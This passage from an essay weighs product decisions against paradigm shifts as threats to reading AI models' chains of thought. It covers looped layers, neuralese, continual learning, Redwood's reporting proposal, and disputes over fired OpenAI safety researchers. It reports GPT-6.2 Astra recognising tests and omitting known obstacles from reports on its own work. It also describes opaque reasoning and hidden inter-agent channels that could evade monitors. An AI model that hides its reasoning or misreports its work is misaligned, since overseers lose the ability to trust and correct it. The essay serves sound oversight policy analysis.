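The table compares seven of the earlier cases. In the last column, "learning from experience" means that the results of the model's own work changed its weights.

| Date | Property weakened | Change | Commercial reason | Can the company reverse it? | Learning from experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stateless sessions | ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats | Users want an assistant that knows them | Yes, by switching memory off | No |
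| April 2025 | Developer-controlled training data | OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training signals | Answers that users like | Yes, within about a day | Yes |
| August 2025 | Central hosting | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested | Keeping paying subscribers | Yes, but the model stayed in ChatGPT for six more months | Indirectly, because training on approval made users more attached |
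| March 2026 | Developer-controlled training data | Cursor described retraining Composer on real use about every five hours | A better coding agent | Partly, because data from a faulty version can pass on its habits | Yes |
| 2026 | Finite context | Agents used summaries, notes and sub-agents to work across many windows | Longer jobs | Yes, by changing the software | No |
| September 2026 | Bounded computation per forward pass | OpenAI reportedly repeated layers in GPT-6 Astra | More ability for less memory | Only by running fewer loops or replacing the model | No |
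| November 2026 | Central hosting of one tested version | Trajectory's clients retrained their own versions of open models | Assistants that fit one business | Partly, client by client | Yes |

All seven changes had commercial reasons, and three involved no learning from experience. But where learning did play a direct part, using it was itself a product decision. If a new way of learning spreads, companies will probably adopt it for similar reasons, so product decisions and paradigm shifts overlap as causes. Past losses also can't show how bad a change that hasn't happened yet would be.

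The table omits the suspension of Claude Fable 5 because a government ordered it and Anthropic's control of its servers worked as intended. Publishing a model's weights is also a product decision, and the hardest one to reverse.

Most of the other changes are easier to reverse technically than commercially. OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT's memory, but its users would complain and its rivals would still offer the feature. Even lost monitorability may be partly recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

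$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ before anyone reads the chain of thought $C$, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject a piece of code, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its chain of thought lets a reader predict the decision 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text carries about 0.53 bits.

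The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't reward the model for evading one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less informative through earlier training. However, the researchers had degraded those models on purpose. A model that can decide in one pass may also write a summary that matches its decision but doesn't show how the decision was made.

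### Small losses with each release

The argument that product decisions are the bigger threat starts from the fact that, although loops save memory, every extra loop uses computing power that could have gone into writing more tokens. Suppose one answer can use a million layer runs, each of which takes one token through one layer. A 100-layer model can then write 10,000 tokens. If it runs its layers twice for each token, it can write 5,000, and if it runs them a thousand times, it can write ten.

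Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* argues that developers look for the best balance between the number of tokens and the computation behind each one, and guesses that OpenAI found it at two to four loops. The written reasoning gets shorter because that balance uses fewer tokens, even if nobody at the company wants the reasoning to be less readable. For now, the same tradeoff also discourages developers from adding very many loops.

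The loss can still grow with each release. If every new model could be up to twice as deep as the one before it, the fifth could be 32 times as deep as the starting point, even though no single step looked drastic. A limit based on one fixed model would prevent this. Pachocki compared Astra with a fixed model, GPT-4, but he was describing OpenAI's current models and didn't promise to keep later ones within that range.

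GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of such a step. OpenAI found that it was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra on some tests, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work (quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI responded with its strongest safeguards so far and released the model. That may have been reasonable for one release, but a series of such decisions could use up the safety margin that each relied on.

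Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to read models' reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it. The roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, and included Pachocki (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra fourteen months after the paper. The company's November study, by Pachocki and colleagues, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. On that view, continued progress within the current paradigm is enough to reduce monitorability, even if no paradigm shift occurs.

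Competition discourages companies from keeping their models shallow. A company that does so pays more for the same performance, while its rivals benefit from any loops they add. Each company might prefer that everyone's models stay readable and still be better off adding loops, whatever the others do.

### A sudden loss of several properties

People who worry more about a paradigm shift can accept all of this. They argue that gradual losses leave time to respond, while a new kind of system might not. *The Specter Of Neuralese* considers a system that reasons in its internal numbers instead of words ("neuralese"), looping until it has finished the problem without writing down any steps. *AI 2027*, a scenario the essay's author helped write, described such a system. If developers could train one, it would avoid the bottleneck of putting thoughts into words.

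Astral Codex Ten argues that transformers do not currently reason in internal numbers because they learn to reason from human text. They have read people puzzling through problems in words but have seen nothing comparable in internal numbers. This obstacle comes from their training, so a system that learned to reason from its own results could overcome it. Silver and Sutton want to build systems of roughly this kind.

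Such a system might also keep an opaque memory and update its weights during a task, and would then lose several reassurances at once. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards, and each misses a harmful act 20% of the time. All four miss it 0.16% of the time. If the company loses one safeguard, the figure rises to 0.8%, and if it loses three, to 20%. Three separate product decisions that each removed one safeguard would also raise it to 20%, but the company could strengthen the remaining safeguards after the first decision, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring of Astra's tool use. Real safeguards also share weaknesses, so several of them would miss the same act more often than in this example.

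A continual learner would also be harder to roll back. Its useful knowledge and bad behaviors would be stored in the same weights, so restoring an old version would remove both. By then, the company's customers might depend on what the model had learned from them.

Pachocki warns that research by AI systems could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His precedent is mathematics, where OpenAI upgraded the model it was using on open problems and answers to long-standing questions then began to arrive one after another. He thinks simple ideas in machine learning may also have gone unnoticed for years, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up, even with help from AI. His warning supports the fear of rapid change more than the fear of learning from experience,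 because the advances he has in mind are better ways to train a predictor on existing data.

The evidence that learning from experience itself makes reasoning harder to monitor is mixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a March 2026 study in which researchers gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut models' success at following such instructions by more than a factor of ten. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase such control. Both findings may be right, since the studies covered different models and training, but they don't support a general rule that more reinforcement learning makes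 models better at controlling their chains of thought.

So far, product decisions explain the losses better than paradigm shifts do. A paradigm shift could cause a larger loss, but there is much less direct evidence for this. Companies make the decision in both cases, so rules that limit their choices about architecture and training could help with either.

### Redwood's proposal for public reports

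Redwood Research published its proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on 10 September 2026, nine days after the story about Astra's loops. The proposal asks companies for three things, all meant to inform the debate rather than forbid a design.

Redwood mainly asks companies for regular, independently verified reports of the opaque serial depth of every near-frontier model. It counts as near-frontier any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only for research, partly because a design is easier to abandon before the company has built a product on it. Companies would report roughly how depth varies across these models, including the depth of the deepest one in regular use, and would publish how they calculated it.

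Redwood also wants to know whether agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, whether their shared memories are readable, and whether one agent receives parts of another's KV cache. Measuring depth alone could miss these channels, because some ways of sharing the cache would let agents communicate unseen while adding little to the depth.

One of the other two requests is that companies share what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results. The other is that they publish a policy identifying the designs they consider risky, the evidence they would need before using one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood asks companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes to such designs, so that outsiders could notice a change of direction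 before a product appeared.

The proposal might not give early warning of one kind of paradigm shift, because Redwood's rules for depth don't count weight updates between runs. A company could begin training its model continuously on customers' work and report the same depth as before. The request for evidence about training methods might reveal this, but the depth figure would not.

An alternative is to limit what a model can hide, whatever its design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a post on an online forum, argues that developers who think opaque reasoning will be harmless should be able to prove it on tests of monitoring and auditing. Companies could then agree on those tests without agreeing about architecture. The tests would also cover changes that nobody had thought to forbid, including new ways of learning. Unlike a depth figure, however, test results depend on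 the model's behaviour, and models increasingly recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra does, so a good result might not reflect ordinary use.

European law already supports some reporting. According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it reaches the market. The report covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The samples let officials check the company's conclusions, but inputs and outputs would still be available if a model stopped reasoning in text.

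### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had pushed for an industry-wide commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper on monitorability, which Wang co-authored. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Balesni had helped write an internal proposal by August under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He said he had discussed it with a board member and, with OpenAI's permission, shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist.

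After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked to see messages that the researchers had exchanged with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking confidential information.

The researchers say the company gave them different reasons. Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

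On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Their main requests, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, were that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, preserve the monitorability of its leading models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak and Balesni believe their advocacy was the real reason for their dismissal.

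OpenAI denied this the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not specify the breach. They agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

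Outsiders can't settle which account is right, because the researchers are describing conversations and OpenAI is relying on findings it hasn't published, but the effect on oversight doesn't depend entirely on the answer. Redwood suggested that outside verifiers could check a company's depth figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, as long as staff could report false figures to them. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed is a poor source for such interviews or reports. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

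### Commitments since, and the objections of secrecy and cost

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards, which is close to the question Redwood wants answered. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

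Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, but told its employees not to share some kinds of information, including model architectures. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic considered these especially likely to leak. The restriction covers the subject Redwood most wants companies to report on.

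Companies' concern about secrecy is understandable, because a competitor that learned how a model saves computing power could copy the method. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes contracts that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and quotes a person familiar with such work on how often trade secrets overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but it recommends giving depth only as a multiple of an open model's, which would reveal very little to rivals about how to build the model.

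OpenAI has since shown that it will publish sensitive figures when it sees a reason to. When it released its perplexity measurements in November, Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors judge OpenAI's position but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Depth figures might reveal more about design, but Pachocki had already publicly compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's.

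Cost is a harder objection, because disclosure doesn't make readable reasoning cheaper. Suppose a model without loops needs 5,000 more tokens than a looped one to solve the same problem. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, those extra tokens cost the customer 25 cents. At a million such requests a day, that is $250,000 daily. A company that absorbed the difference alone would lose money to competitors that didn't, so it has reason to want a rule that covers them all.

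So far, AI companies have only discussed creating a standards body. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Under Pachocki's more specific November proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross them only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

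A limit of this kind might slow the pretraining advances that Pachocki expects, but it would guard poorly against a shift to learning from experience. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that perplexity may not capture large gains from training after pretraining, and that developers with different data and tokens may struggle to compare scores. A company that trained an agent from experience alone, with no human text, could build a very capable system that predicted text badly and so never came near the limit. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover that case, and he hasn't yet said what they should be.
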